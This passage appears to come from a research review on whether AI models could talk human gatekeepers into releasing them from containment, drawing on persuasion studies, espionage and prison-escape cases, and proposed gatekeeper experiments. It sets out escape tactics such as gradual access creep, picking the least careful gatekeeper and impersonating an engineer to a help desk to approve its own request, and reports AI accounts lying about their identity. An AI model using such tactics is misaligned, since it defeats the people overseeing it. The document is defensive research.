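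Simulated targets also followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, except in the investment scenario. This casts doubt on one of the more practical results, that the persuader's success rate in the simulation was 23 percentage points lower when the warden explained its suspicions than when it could only signal a risk. In the 15-month phishing trial, real employees did no better with a notice that listed reasons than with a short one. Emails differ from conversations, but an organisation should test whether explanations help people before it relies on them.

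Wachowiak and colleagues describe COAX-BENCH as a stress test and a way to compare wardens, not as a substitute for measuring how susceptible people are.

### The same messages, two kinds of target

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested persuaders on a programmed target as well as on people. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could work out what its target believes and wants (an ability called theory of mind) and use this to plan what to say.

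In one game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Nine facts describe the proposals, and the target doesn't know four of them. Two of the missing facts would persuade the target, but the other two would lead it to choose a different proposal, so telling it everything fails. The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the "revealed" condition, but has to ask in the "hidden" condition.

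A persuader could also win by luck. If it states n facts at random, possibly repeating itself, it avoids both harmful facts with probability (7/9)^n. If it does avoid them, it hits both useful ones with probability 1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n. Its chance of winning is therefore

(7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

which is never more than 7.5%, the value at n = 6.

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its choice only when the facts favoured another proposal. In the second, people played the bot's part, with assigned values and a bonus for choosing well. In the third, people acted on their own values. The persuaders were human participants and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

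| Target | o3, hidden | Humans, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a part | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

A developer who tested o3 only on the bot in the hidden condition would have concluded that it persuaded no better than chance and much worse than a person. With real people in that condition, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, though its small leads could be due to chance. In the revealed condition, its leads were statistically significant.

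The most direct evidence against using the bot as a stand-in for people comes from the conversations in the second experiment. Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after reading the same facts. In the hidden condition, o3 persuaded 51% of the people but would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time.

Given what they had heard, people almost never made a worse choice than the bot would have made, and in 19% of games they made a better one, so bad reasoning doesn't explain this result. But they were more cooperative than the bot. They could volunteer what they wanted to know, and when two proposals looked equally good, they could go along with the persuader, whereas the bot always kept its first choice. An organisation could ask a gatekeeper to handle ties as the bot did, by refusing a request when the case for it is only as good as the case against it.

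The human samples were small after exclusions. In the third experiment, the researchers dropped 224 of the 370 completed games because the targets' first choices didn't fit their survey answers. The 94% comes from 18 games, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 73%. o3 is also an old model, so its failure to draw out the bot's preferences is weak evidence about current models.

A model that has worked with an engineer for months may not need to ask about her views. It would already know which arguments she accepts and which risks she worries about, so its situation would be closer to the revealed condition, where o3 did best against every kind of target.

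### Following a belief from message to message

Researchers can also try to build a better simulated person from human data. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a proposition with GPT-5 and rated their agreement after each of its messages, instead of only before and after the conversation.

The ratings fell into two patterns. Among 44 people, agreement moved by an average of 4 points out of 100. Among the other 40, it moved by an average of 44 points, mostly early on, and then partly reversed. The overall average of about 23 points describes both groups poorly, so a similar average for gatekeepers would be a poor guide to how many of them crossed the threshold for approval.

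The researchers then built a simulated target with explicit beliefs. For each proposition, they drew up a network of related beliefs, three or four on average. For example, someone who believes that short videos reduce attention spans is more likely to agree that social media make people stupid. The simulator splits each incoming message into claims and raises or lowers the probability of the beliefs each claim is relevant to. It updates the probability of the proposition accordingly, and a language model then writes the reply.

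An AI judge rated how human the resulting conversations and belief changes looked. The new simulator scored 81 out of 100, real people scored 80, and an ordinary language model playing the target scored 65. But looking human to another model is a weak test. The researchers also compared the simulators' final beliefs with those of particular people who had started with similar views. The average errors were almost the same for the new simulator (0.143) and the ordinary model (0.145). That comparison used 76 people and one proposition, and Moore and colleagues call it a pilot.

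They found more striking evidence against ordinary simulated targets by testing a persuader that only repeated that the proposition was true, or false. An ordinary model playing the target changed its belief more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, on internet censorship, GPT-5 left the target's belief at about 3%, while repetition raised it to 92%.

Switching to the new simulator also changed the ranking of persuaders. The repeating persuader came second out of six against the ordinary model, ahead of most of the leading models of early 2026, but last against the new simulator. The assumption that it would also rank low with people is reasonable but untested, because no human participant faced it. A developer who trained a persuader to succeed against the ordinary model could end up with one that had only learned to repeat itself.

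Even a simulator that tracked human beliefs perfectly would cover only one of the five steps to a release, the third, in which a belief changes. Moore and colleagues left out trust between the two parties, and their targets never had to act on what they believed.

### Choosing what to test on people

Simulation is still useful for deciding which experiments on people are worth running. A developer could test fifty kinds of access request on a dozen target models, then try the most successful ones on human participants, along with a few that failed in case those work on people. Including a persuader that only repeats its request would show which target models yield to anything. If the persuaders rank differently from one target model to another, the developer shouldn't trust any of the rankings.

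None of this gives a release rate for human gatekeepers. Simulated targets were harder to persuade than people in some of these comparisons and easier in others, so it's unclear whether to correct their results upwards or downwards.

Tests of an automated approver are different because the model is the actual gatekeeper, not a substitute for a human. If an organisation lets a model approve routine requests, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, it can test that same model with thousands of attempts at persuasion and count how many succeed. The resulting rate measures the gatekeeper directly, but it holds only for that model, with those instructions, against the persuaders and requests in the test.

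## Case records: insiders, guards, help desks and deployed AI

Spies, prison workers and help-desk staff had a lot to lose, unlike a simulated engineer, who has no career and can't go to prison. Some of them gave in anyway. Investigators have traced a few of these cases over several years, far longer than any of the experiments lasted. But investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong, so their records contain much more about people who gave in than about people who refused.

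### Americans who spied

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who spied or tried to. Of these, 68 began before 1980, 74 in the 1980s and 67 from 1990 onwards. The study used the database of PERSEREC, a personnel security research centre that the US Defense Department set up in 1986 after learning that a Navy radioman who handled codes had been betraying secrets for 20 years.

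Most people in the latest group (59%) volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter of the group, and friends or relatives recruited the rest. The true share of recruits may be higher, because volunteers are probably easier to catch. Volunteers most often began by contacting a foreign embassy, and the FBI is known to watch the embassies they are most likely to approach. Even so, an organisation that considered only what a model might say to its gatekeepers would overlook any gatekeeper who already wanted to help the model.

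Herbig also sorted the 209 people by their main motive:

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 of 68 | 47 of 74 | 25 of 67 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ingratiation, or trying to win or keep someone's favour, was rarely the main motive, but it played some part for 22 of the 67 people in the latest group, compared with 6 of the 68 in the earliest. Personal relationships therefore seem to contribute to many betrayals that they wouldn't have caused by themselves. These figures depend on researchers' judgments from published accounts, though, and caught spies tend to describe themselves generously, so someone who spied for money may say they were helping a friend.

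Several motives combined in the case of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who was passing information to a contact in China, befriended Bergersen in 2006. Kuo paid for restaurants and trips to Las Vegas and offered him a future partnership in a consulting firm. He also let Bergersen believe that the information would go to Taiwan. Kuo first asked for reports that anyone could read, then for restricted documents and eventually for classified ones.

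Bergersen knew throughout that he was breaking a rule. In a video the FBI secretly recorded in a rental car, he said he would go to jail if anyone found out he had shared a report, and Kuo promised only to take notes. An engineer could likewise know that a connection is forbidden and still open it if a model had made the step look small enough. She would be more likely to notice a gradual increase in the model's access if she compared each request with the access it had at the start, instead of with the last request she approved.

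Kuo's other source, James Fondren, had retired from the Air Force when he began writing paid opinion papers for Kuo's contact. He returned to a government job in 2001, regained his Top Secret clearance and kept writing the papers. The vetting evidently didn't end a friendship that was already several years old. If an organisation vets its gatekeepers only when it appoints them, it will also miss any attachment they later form to a model.

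Relationships may matter even more once someone has started spying. Herbig quotes a CIA study that says the bond between a spy and a handler is often "highly personal, intense, and emotional", at least for the spy. Robert Hanssen, who gave secrets to Moscow on and off for 15 years, wrote to his handlers after a missed contact, "I hate silence." A gatekeeper who had improperly granted one request would also have a secret to keep, possibly shared only with the model.

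### Prisoners with time to spare

A prison guard is more like a gatekeeper than a spy is, because the guard's job is to keep someone in, and that person can try again every day. Worley, Marquart and Mullings (2003), in *Prison guard predators*, interviewed 32 American inmates whom the authorities had investigated for inappropriate relationships with security officers. They found that the inmates were very persistent in starting these relationships and fell into three types with quite different motives. Worley, Tewksbury and Frantzen (2010), in *Preventing Fatal Attractions*, used interviews with 32 inmates, possibly the same ones, to look for ways to prevent such relationships.

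The Conversation's *Fishing for favors*, a researcher's account of interviews like these, describes how slowly some inmates worked. One inmate, Felix, gave employees small gifts such as food and waited to see what happened. "Sometimes they take it and sometimes they don't," he said, adding that time was on his side. Another, Tommy, began one relationship by listening to a kitchen supervisor talk about her unhappy marriage. For about two years he had relationships with several employees and got some to smuggle in tobacco, until another inmate reported him.

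Nearly all prison employees have been trained to keep their distance from inmates. According to The Conversation, skilled manipulators get around this training by convincing staff that nobody will be in danger. A model trying to get out of containment would most need to convince its gatekeeper of the same thing.

### Eighty-five nights at Clinton

In June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised them in the prison's tailor shop, had smuggled in hacksaw blades and hidden tools in frozen meat, which a veteran guard, Gene Palmer, delivered to the men. New York's Inspector General questioned more than 170 witnesses, according to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape* (2016), and published a report of about 150 pages.

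The television station WTSP (2016) described that report in detail. The two men began planning in January 2015 and got Mitchell's help immediately, so they must have mostly won her over before they had a plan. She already had a reputation for being too friendly with inmates. She had sexual encounters with Matt and sent Sweat love notes, though news accounts disagree about whether she had affairs with both. In her confession, which The Conversation quotes, Mitchell said she "enjoyed the attention" and the thought of a different life.

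Palmer's reasons were more ordinary. He trusted the men, who made paintings for him and his family. He let them carry items back to their cells and made sure the cells were next to each other. The Inspector General called Mitchell's conduct "willful" and Palmer's "reckless". An engineer who does favours for a model without asking why would be in Palmer's position, and the favours could be just as useful to the model.

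The prison's other safeguards failed too. Officers at the front gate didn't search Mitchell's bag. Sweat left his cell on 85 nights to work on the escape route, and guards should have made more than 400 checks during those nights. The Inspector General concluded that any one of those checks, done properly, would have exposed him. If each check had independently had a 1% chance of catching him, his chance of getting past 400 of them would have been less than 2%. So either the checks were almost worthless or their failures had a common cause, such as guards habitually skipping rounds.

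The prisoners also took advantage of differences between guards. Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape* reports that they chose a night when a guard who didn't make late checks was on duty. A model that could choose when to send a request, or to whom, could do the same. Containment would then depend more on the least careful gatekeeper than on how careful gatekeepers are on average.

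By February 2015, four months before the escape, managers were investigating the relationship between Mitchell and Sweat, but according to Prison Legal News, they failed to interview relevant witnesses. A supervisor testified that Mitchell kept running the tailor shop because staff shortages and production pressures left no other option. A team with a deadline might be just as reluctant to replace an engineer who had become too attached to the model she was guarding.

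Mitchell had agreed to drive the getaway car but never turned up, so the men fled on foot. Police shot Matt dead and captured Sweat within about three weeks. Her refusal helped, but by then the men were already outside the walls. They had also needed months to cut their way out with the tools she gave them, which gave the prison hundreds of chances to stop them. A model that got network access might need only minutes to use it.

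The prison replaced its leadership and searched cells more aggressively afterwards. But the public broadcaster BTPM (2018) reported that another civilian worker at Clinton had an improper relationship with an inmate in 2017. In response, the Inspector General inspected four state prisons without warning and found officers asleep and basement doors unlocked. New rules evidently don't stay effective unless somebody keeps testing whether staff follow them.

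The parallel with AI has limits. A model can't offer a physical relationship, and an employee could imagine running away with Matt and Sweat because they were human. But a model can give someone a lot of attention, and in the week-long scam study by Gressel and colleagues, participants trusted an AI that did so more than they trusted a human partner.

### Resetting a password for a stranger

Help-desk workers give out access as part of their job, and they can't see who is asking. On 11 August 2023, criminals phoned the help desk of Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, according to court documents described by the cybersecurity news site The Record. The IT company Cognizant had run that desk for more than ten years. Clorox says it had told Cognizant never to reset anyone's login details without verifying the caller's identity.

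Clorox sued Cognizant in 2025 and included three partial transcripts in its complaint. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) reports that the transcripts allegedly show support staff resetting passwords without even asking for an employee number. Clorox shut down some of its systems after the attack, and the disruption led to product shortages. SecurityWeek notes that a link to the criminal group Scattered Spider was suspected but not confirmed. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably, and that it wasn't responsible for Clorox's cybersecurity.

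These are allegations in a lawsuit, and the party making them chose which parts of the calls to quote. If the transcripts are representative, the caller hardly had to persuade anyone. The pretext was that an employee needed a new password, which is what most callers to a help desk want. As with Hofling's nurses, a clear rule gave little protection when the request looked like everyday work.

The case also suggests a way around a careful gatekeeper. A contained model with access to a help desk could pose as the engineer, try to get her password reset, and then approve its own request. She might never hear about the conversation. Anyone who can restore or reassign a gatekeeper's access is therefore also a gatekeeper, though they may not have been told this.

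### People who took an AI's side

In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA, which he had been testing for hateful and discriminatory language, was sentient. He argued its case to his managers and then to the public, and published an edited transcript of his conversations with it. He also said that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer, and he invited one to talk to it. Google rejected his conclusion, put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him that July.

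Lemoine's job was to test LaMDA, but he came to believe that he owed it something and risked his career by acting on that belief. He did this for a model far weaker than today's. As far as is publicly known, he didn't give LaMDA access to networks or tools, so this wasn't the kind of release that people fear. In Herbig's terms, Lemoine's motive was closest to divided loyalties, the main motive of 24 of the 67 most recent spies. Someone like him may be hard to bribe or frighten but still think that a model deserves to be let out.

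Many more people took the side of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. When OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and some described it as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

These users wanted to keep a product they liked or had come to depend on. They couldn't release an AI from containment, and there is no good evidence that GPT-4o tried to recruit them. But they got OpenAI to reverse a decision about which model to run, at least for a while. A developer that wanted to withdraw a popular model because it was unsafe might face the same pressure from people who had no role in guarding it.

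ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so if even one in ten thousand became devoted enough to campaign, there would be tens of thousands of campaigners. A contained model talks to a few people chosen by its developer, and most likely none of them would be that devoted. But even a small group can include such a person, as Lemoine was one of a limited number of employees working with LaMDA.

### The refusals nobody recorded

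The models publicly reported to have left their test environments appear to have exploited technical weaknesses or used access they already had, and none is known to have got out by persuading a person.

How reassuring this is depends on how many models have tried, which nobody knows. If gatekeepers had refused all of 1,000 independent attempts, the release rate would probably be below 0.3%. If there had been only ten attempts, it could be as high as 26%. In a rare recorded attempt, an agent used fake identities to press an open-source maintainer during AISI's tests, and the maintainer refused.

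The records of human cases have the same gap. The number of known cases is roughly

attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that a success comes to light

Ten known cases could come from 100 attempts if 20% succeeded and half of the successes were discovered. They could also come from 100,000 attempts if 0.02% succeeded and the discovery rate was the same. An organisation would need very different precautions in each situation, but it could not tell from the ten case files which one it was in.

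Herbig acknowledges that there are undoubtedly spies nobody has caught. The number of people who turned down a recruiter is also unknown, and may be much larger. The closest thing to a count of refusals in these prison interviews is Felix's remark that some employees didn't take his gifts.

Studying only the people who gave in also makes it hard to tell what caused them to. Imagine a prison with 1,000 guards, ten of whom smuggle something in for an inmate. Eight of the ten had earlier accepted a small gift. That looks like strong evidence that gifts are dangerous, but it depends on the guards who didn't smuggle:

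| Guards who accepted a gift | Smuggling rate with a gift | Smuggling rate without |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 1,000 | 10% (8 of 80) | 0.2% (2 of 920) |
| 800 of 1,000 | 1% (8 of 800) | 1% (2 of 200) |

A gift is a serious warning sign in the first prison but gives the warden no information in the second. Worley and colleagues chose inmates whom the authorities had already investigated, so their interviews can show how relationships developed but not which prison the table describes. Similarly, a third of recent spies wanted to please someone, but so do many loyal employees. Experiments such as Happ and colleagues' chocolate study are better evidence that gifts have an effect, because they include people who got nothing until later.

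Courthouse News reports that the 2015 escape from the Clinton prison was the first in its 150 years, which suggests that prisoners there very rarely talked their way to complete freedom. But the investigation also uncovered widespread smuggling by guards and other staff, according to Prison Legal News, so small breaches seem to have been common. How reassuring this record is for AI containment depends on how much a model could do with a small breach. A model given one badly chosen permission may be able to get the rest by itself, whereas a prisoner can't use smuggled tobacco to get out.

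### Why there are so few traces outside the laboratory

Tadepalli found no sign of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026, although one might expect to see its effects everywhere if AI really is more persuasive than champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and admitted that the ads weren't very effective. Republican groups did about 90% of that spending, yet Democrats outperformed the polls in key races by about four points.

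This is weak evidence about persuasion in conversation. An AI-generated advertisement can't answer a viewer's doubts, and an election result reflects so many influences that a modest effect of AI could easily go unnoticed. The Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements.

Tadepalli's figures on chatbots are more informative. In one campaign, chatbots texted voters, and only 1.7% of those targeted replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Even if the chatbot had changed the vote of everyone who stayed that long, it would have won over at most about one in 300 of the people targeted.

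Tadepalli also points to foreign influence campaigns that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. A campaign that blended in well would be less likely to appear in a report, so the known campaigns are probably clumsier than average.

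Tadepalli's main explanation is that people in experiments have agreed to listen, while people elsewhere can ignore a message or close the door. Simon similarly argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. An AI's arguments cost almost nothing to produce, but the saving is only 25% to 52% because reaching people is still expensive.

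Linch, writing for the research group Forethought, rates current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, which here includes building relationships, holding the attention of large audiences and deceiving people, as well as winning arguments. The rating is lower than the experiments suggest because Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to achieve in the world. But if AI achieves little there because it struggles to get people's attention, it could still be highly persuasive once a conversation has started.

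One field experiment that Linch discusses supports this reading. On ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. When OpenAI had contractors grade written arguments of this kind, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich later had AI accounts argue on the forum itself, without telling anyone, and these did better than about 98% of users. AI therefore ranked higher on the forum, where people had asked to hear the other side, than in OpenAI's test.

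The AI accounts also lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, and these lies may have made their arguments more effective than honest ones. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. The study is still some of the best evidence that AI can persuade people who don't know they are in an experiment, though visitors to ChangeMyView are unusually open to changing their minds and lose nothing by doing so.

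### Someone whose job is to listen

Tadepalli limits his conclusion to politics and social media, and his explanation doesn't apply well to a gatekeeper. An engineer who handles a model's requests can't treat them as junk mail. Her job guarantees the first two of the five steps to a release, in which the model reaches a person and she engages. The campaign's chatbot lost more than 98% of its targets at those two steps.

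The participants in Kalla's eight-week field experiment could also avoid the subject. But in the prison and help-desk cases, dealing with the persuader was part of the job. Mitchell supervised Matt and Sweat at work, and Clorox's help desk was there to take calls. Such cases can't show how often persuasion succeeds, but they show that it can have very large effects when the target has to deal with the persuader.

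Persuaders in experiments have other advantages besides attention. Tadepalli suspects that people who sign up for a study don't hold their opinions very strongly, and Simon thinks that changing an established view is harder than getting someone's attention. Both points suggest that a gatekeeper would be harder to persuade than a study participant, because a gatekeeper has a duty to refuse and presumably takes it seriously. Tadepalli adds that participants trust the AI as a source by default. A gatekeeper shouldn't, but a model that has done honest work for months may have earned that trust.

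Voters are also protected because anyone who hears one side's argument during an election will probably hear the other side's. The engineer may hear only from the model, with nobody arguing for leaving the connection closed. An organisation could assign a colleague to argue that side for the requests that matter most.

Inattention also has opposite effects in the two settings. A voter who ignores a chatbot stays unpersuaded, but a gatekeeper who stops paying attention may keep pressing "approve", as users of Claude Code do for more than 90% of its requests. The guards at Clinton weren't listening to Sweat either, and he was able to work for 85 nights because they skipped their rounds. An organisation can make a gatekeeper's inattention as harmless as a voter's by having every request expire unless she actively grants it, and by making approval take more thought than clicking a button.

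## Experiments that could replace the role-plays

In one of Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, a confined AI asks its safety operator, played by another model, for internet access. Putting a person in that role would give much better evidence than more AI-box games. It wouldn't be especially hard, because researchers have already used most of the necessary methods, though not all in one study. The rest of this section is a proposal, except where it describes a named study.

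### An hour as a gatekeeper

Each participant spends an hour guarding an AI agent that does office tasks in a restricted environment. She gets ten requests to widen its access and a one-page policy that says when to approve them. Eight of the requests meet the policy and two don't. She knows that most are legitimate, but not how many. She can question the requester or look up the facts in a task log, which takes about a minute.

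Every request has a legitimate and an illegitimate version, which differ only in the log. For example, if the agent asks to download a software package, then according to the log either the task needs it or the agent already has it. Each gatekeeper gets one version at random, because otherwise the illegitimate requests might just look odder than the legitimate ones. Wachowiak and colleagues already use a similar design in one of their simulated scenarios, where the target guards a classified file and has to verify a passcode that only the honest requester knows.

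The software records whether she opens the log. Persuasion may work mainly by making a check seem unnecessary, and if so, an organisation could require the check.

Any approval that the policy forbids counts as a release, even if the gatekeeper doesn't understand what she has approved. She has to pass a short quiz on the policy before she starts, because otherwise a release caused by confusion could be mistaken for one caused by persuasion. Wachowiak and colleagues first tried their study on 23 extra people to make sure the scenarios were easy to understand.

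### Five ways of asking

The researchers assign each gatekeeper at random to one of five arms:

| Arm | What the gatekeeper sees | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | One of the most capable models argues for each request and answers questions | Measures the danger from current AI |
| Weaker model | An older or smaller model does the same | Shows whether ability matters |
| Skilled human | A professional does the same, posing as the AI | Shows whether AI adds to the danger people already pose |
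| Fixed written request | One plain sentence, with no replies | Shows how much the conversation adds |
| No request | A list of tasks and their restrictions, which she can change | Shows how often people widen access unasked |

The last two arms are the control groups that the AI-box games lacked. Akbulut and colleagues' information cards did a similar job.

Each requester should try equally hard to get good and bad requests approved. If the model argued at length only for the bad ones, gatekeepers would soon learn to refuse any request with a long argument. Some models may decline to argue for a bad request. Researchers should report those cases separately, because a model that declines may still be very persuasive.

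The best people for the human arm are probably security testers, whose job is to trick employees into breaking rules. They should have time to practise and earn a bonus for each release. The human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* had such incentives, but they were debaters, canvassers and members of the public.

### Online workers, security staff and AI developers

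Online workers are the easiest gatekeepers to recruit, and a study can afford hundreds of them. But they usually have no experience as guards, so the experiment also needs staff with security training and people who work at AI laboratories.

Levy and colleagues, who have proposed experiments that compare honest and misleading AI, expect laboratory staff to be hard to recruit because they are in such demand. If only 30 took part and none released the AI, the true release rate among laboratory staff could still be as high as 9.5%.

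A small group of experts is more useful if they face exactly the same requests as the online workers. If security staff released the agent half as often as online workers did in the frontier-model arm, researchers would have some basis for adjusting the online workers' results in the other arms. They should check the adjustment in at least one more arm, because training might protect people better against a human con artist than against an AI, or the reverse.

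### Paying for the right answer

In the role-plays, a gatekeeper could always win by refusing everything. In this experiment, she earns £1 for each legitimate request she approves, £4 for each illegitimate one she refuses, and nothing for a mistake. With eight legitimate requests and two illegitimate ones, she earns £16 if she judges them all correctly, but only £8 if she refuses everything or approves everything.

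With these payments, if she thinks a request is legitimate with probability q, she can expect to earn £q by approving it and £4(1 − q) by refusing it. She should therefore approve if q is above 80%. Since 80% of the requests are legitimate, always approving and always refusing would earn her the same on average.

An organisation guarding something dangerous would want its staff to be more cautious than that. But raising the payment for a correct refusal to £10 would again reward stubbornness, because someone who refused everything would earn £20 out of a possible £28.

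The researchers could let a randomly chosen tenth of gatekeepers play for ten times as much money, although no bonus can match the prospect of losing a job. If these gatekeepers released the agent as often as the others did, that would weaken the objection that people give in only because the stakes are small.

### Telling good judgment from caution

A gatekeeper can reduce wrongful releases by judging better or just by refusing more. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. Its measure of judgment is called d′ ("d-prime"):

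d′ = z(correct approvals) − z(wrongful releases)

Correct approvals are the share of legitimate requests the gatekeeper approves, and wrongful releases are the share of illegitimate requests she approves. The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%.

| Correct approvals | Wrongful releases | d′ |
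|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.84 |
| 92% | 39% | 1.68 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gatekeeper in the second row approves as many good requests as the one in the first, but her judgment is half as good as measured by d′. A persuader could move a gatekeeper from the first row to the third by making her more willing to approve everything. Her d′ would stay the same while her releases nearly doubled, so researchers should report the release rate and d′ together.

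Existing results give some idea of what to expect. Yan's participants, whose assistant didn't try to persuade them, approved 94% of necessary actions and 40.3% of unnecessary ones, a d′ of 1.80. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, honest requesters succeeded 93.0% of the time and dishonest ones 32.2%, after adjusting for differences between scenarios and models, a d′ of 1.94. With a warden, the rates fell to 82.3% and 7.4%, and d′ rose to 2.37. The warden made the simulated targets better at telling honest requesters from dishonest ones and more inclined to refuse.

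Researchers already use d′ for related tasks. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* describes a ten-minute test in which people rate 40 emails, a mix of safe and phishing, from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". Gatekeepers could take a similar test before the experiment, to see whether their scores predict who will release the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies d′ to advice from an AI by comparing how often people accept it when it is right and when it is wrong.

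The function z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so d′ is undefined for a gatekeeper who approves or refuses everything. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common remedy, adding half a case to each count and one to each total. But with eight good requests and two bad ones, this gives a d′ of 0.63 to a gatekeeper who approves everything and −0.63 to one who refuses everything, though neither has told good requests from bad ones. It would be safer to calculate d′ for each arm as a whole, or to fit one statistical model to all the decisions.

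### How many gatekeepers

Suppose 5% of gatekeepers release the agent after a fixed request and 15% after talking to a frontier model. To keep each gatekeeper's result separate, count only the first illegitimate request she decides. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people they need in each arm is approximately

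n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two release rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 5% and 15%, n is about 138, or 690 people for all five arms.

Detecting smaller differences takes many more people, about 1,060 per arm to tell 5% from 8%. Testing several differences at once raises the chance of a false positive. If the researchers planned four comparisons and divided the 5% significance threshold among them, they would need 196 people per arm to tell 5% from 15%.

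Even if none of 300 gatekeepers released the agent, the true release rate could still be close to 1%, because at that rate about one in twenty studies of this size would have no releases. At a 1% rate, an AI would have a 39% chance of at least one release in fifty independent attempts. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 gatekeepers and no releases.

### Why people who share a persuader count for less

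These calculations assume that the gatekeepers' decisions are independent, which won't be quite true in the human arm. If ten testers each talk to about 14 gatekeepers and one tester is unusually persuasive, all 14 of that tester's gatekeepers will be more likely to give in.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of people by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people who share a persuader and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.05, the 138 people in the human arm are worth only about 84 independent ones. If just two testers did all the talking, the 138 would be worth about 31. It is therefore better to hire many persuaders for a few conversations each than a few persuaders for many.

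Differences between individual persuaders may turn out to be a small problem. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the persuasive effects of individuals within the same group had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 percentage points. But that figure is for changing attitudes, and some people may be much better than others at getting someone to break a rule.

Shared scenarios are probably a bigger problem. In the phishing trial at UC San Diego Health, the number of people an email fooled depended heavily on its story. If an experiment used only four scenarios and the correlation within each was 0.1, its estimate of the overall release rate could be no more precise than one from 40 independent people, however many took part. Comparisons between arms are affected less, because every arm uses the same scenarios and an easy one raises all the rates. But a frontier model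 might do much better than a human in one scenario and no better in another, so the researchers would still need a variety of scenarios, perhaps twenty or more.

The frontier-model arm has a similar limitation. If it uses a single model as the persuader, the result is only about that model. Using several models from different companies would support a more general conclusion.

### Four designs

No single experiment can be cheap, realistic and free of ethical problems. The game described above is the first of four designs that would answer different questions:

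| Design | Realism | Rough cost | Ethical difficulty | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid release game online | Low | £36,000 for five arms | Low | Whether AI gets more releases than a skilled human or a plain request |
| Unannounced exercise at work | High | Little extra pay, but a lot of staff time | High | How often one organisation's gatekeepers give in |
| Several weeks with one AI adviser | Medium | £17,000 for two groups, more if many drop out | Medium | Whether a record of honest help makes a release more likely |
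| Ladder of models | Low | £20,000 for six models | Low | Whether releases increase as models improve |

The estimates for the online game and the ladder assume that gatekeepers earn £12 an hour plus an average bonus of £12. They leave out researchers' salaries and platform fees. More than half the cost of the game comes from the human arm, because 138 hours of a professional's time would cost about £19,000 at £140 an hour, the rate the canvassers earned in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

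In the unannounced exercise, an organisation asks its gatekeepers in January whether they would agree to a test sometime that year. Those who agree then get an illegitimate request from an AI during their normal work. If they approve it, the connection leads to a harmless decoy network. Companies already run similar phishing exercises, though they don't usually ask each employee first.

Gatekeepers who know that a test is coming may be more careful, but they ought to expect manipulation anyway. A more serious problem is that people who doubt themselves may not volunteer, so the organisation should report how many declined. Few organisations have enough gatekeepers for a precise estimate. Even if all 60 at one company refused to release the AI, the true release rate could be almost 5%. Several companies could pool their results without revealing whose staff gave in.

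In the several-week study, gatekeepers would work with the same AI for 15 minutes a day on twenty days. Almost all of its requests would be honest, but the last would be a bad one. For a random half of the gatekeepers, that last request would come from an AI they had never worked with. Comparing the two halves would show how much the history matters, which Kalla's experiment couldn't show.

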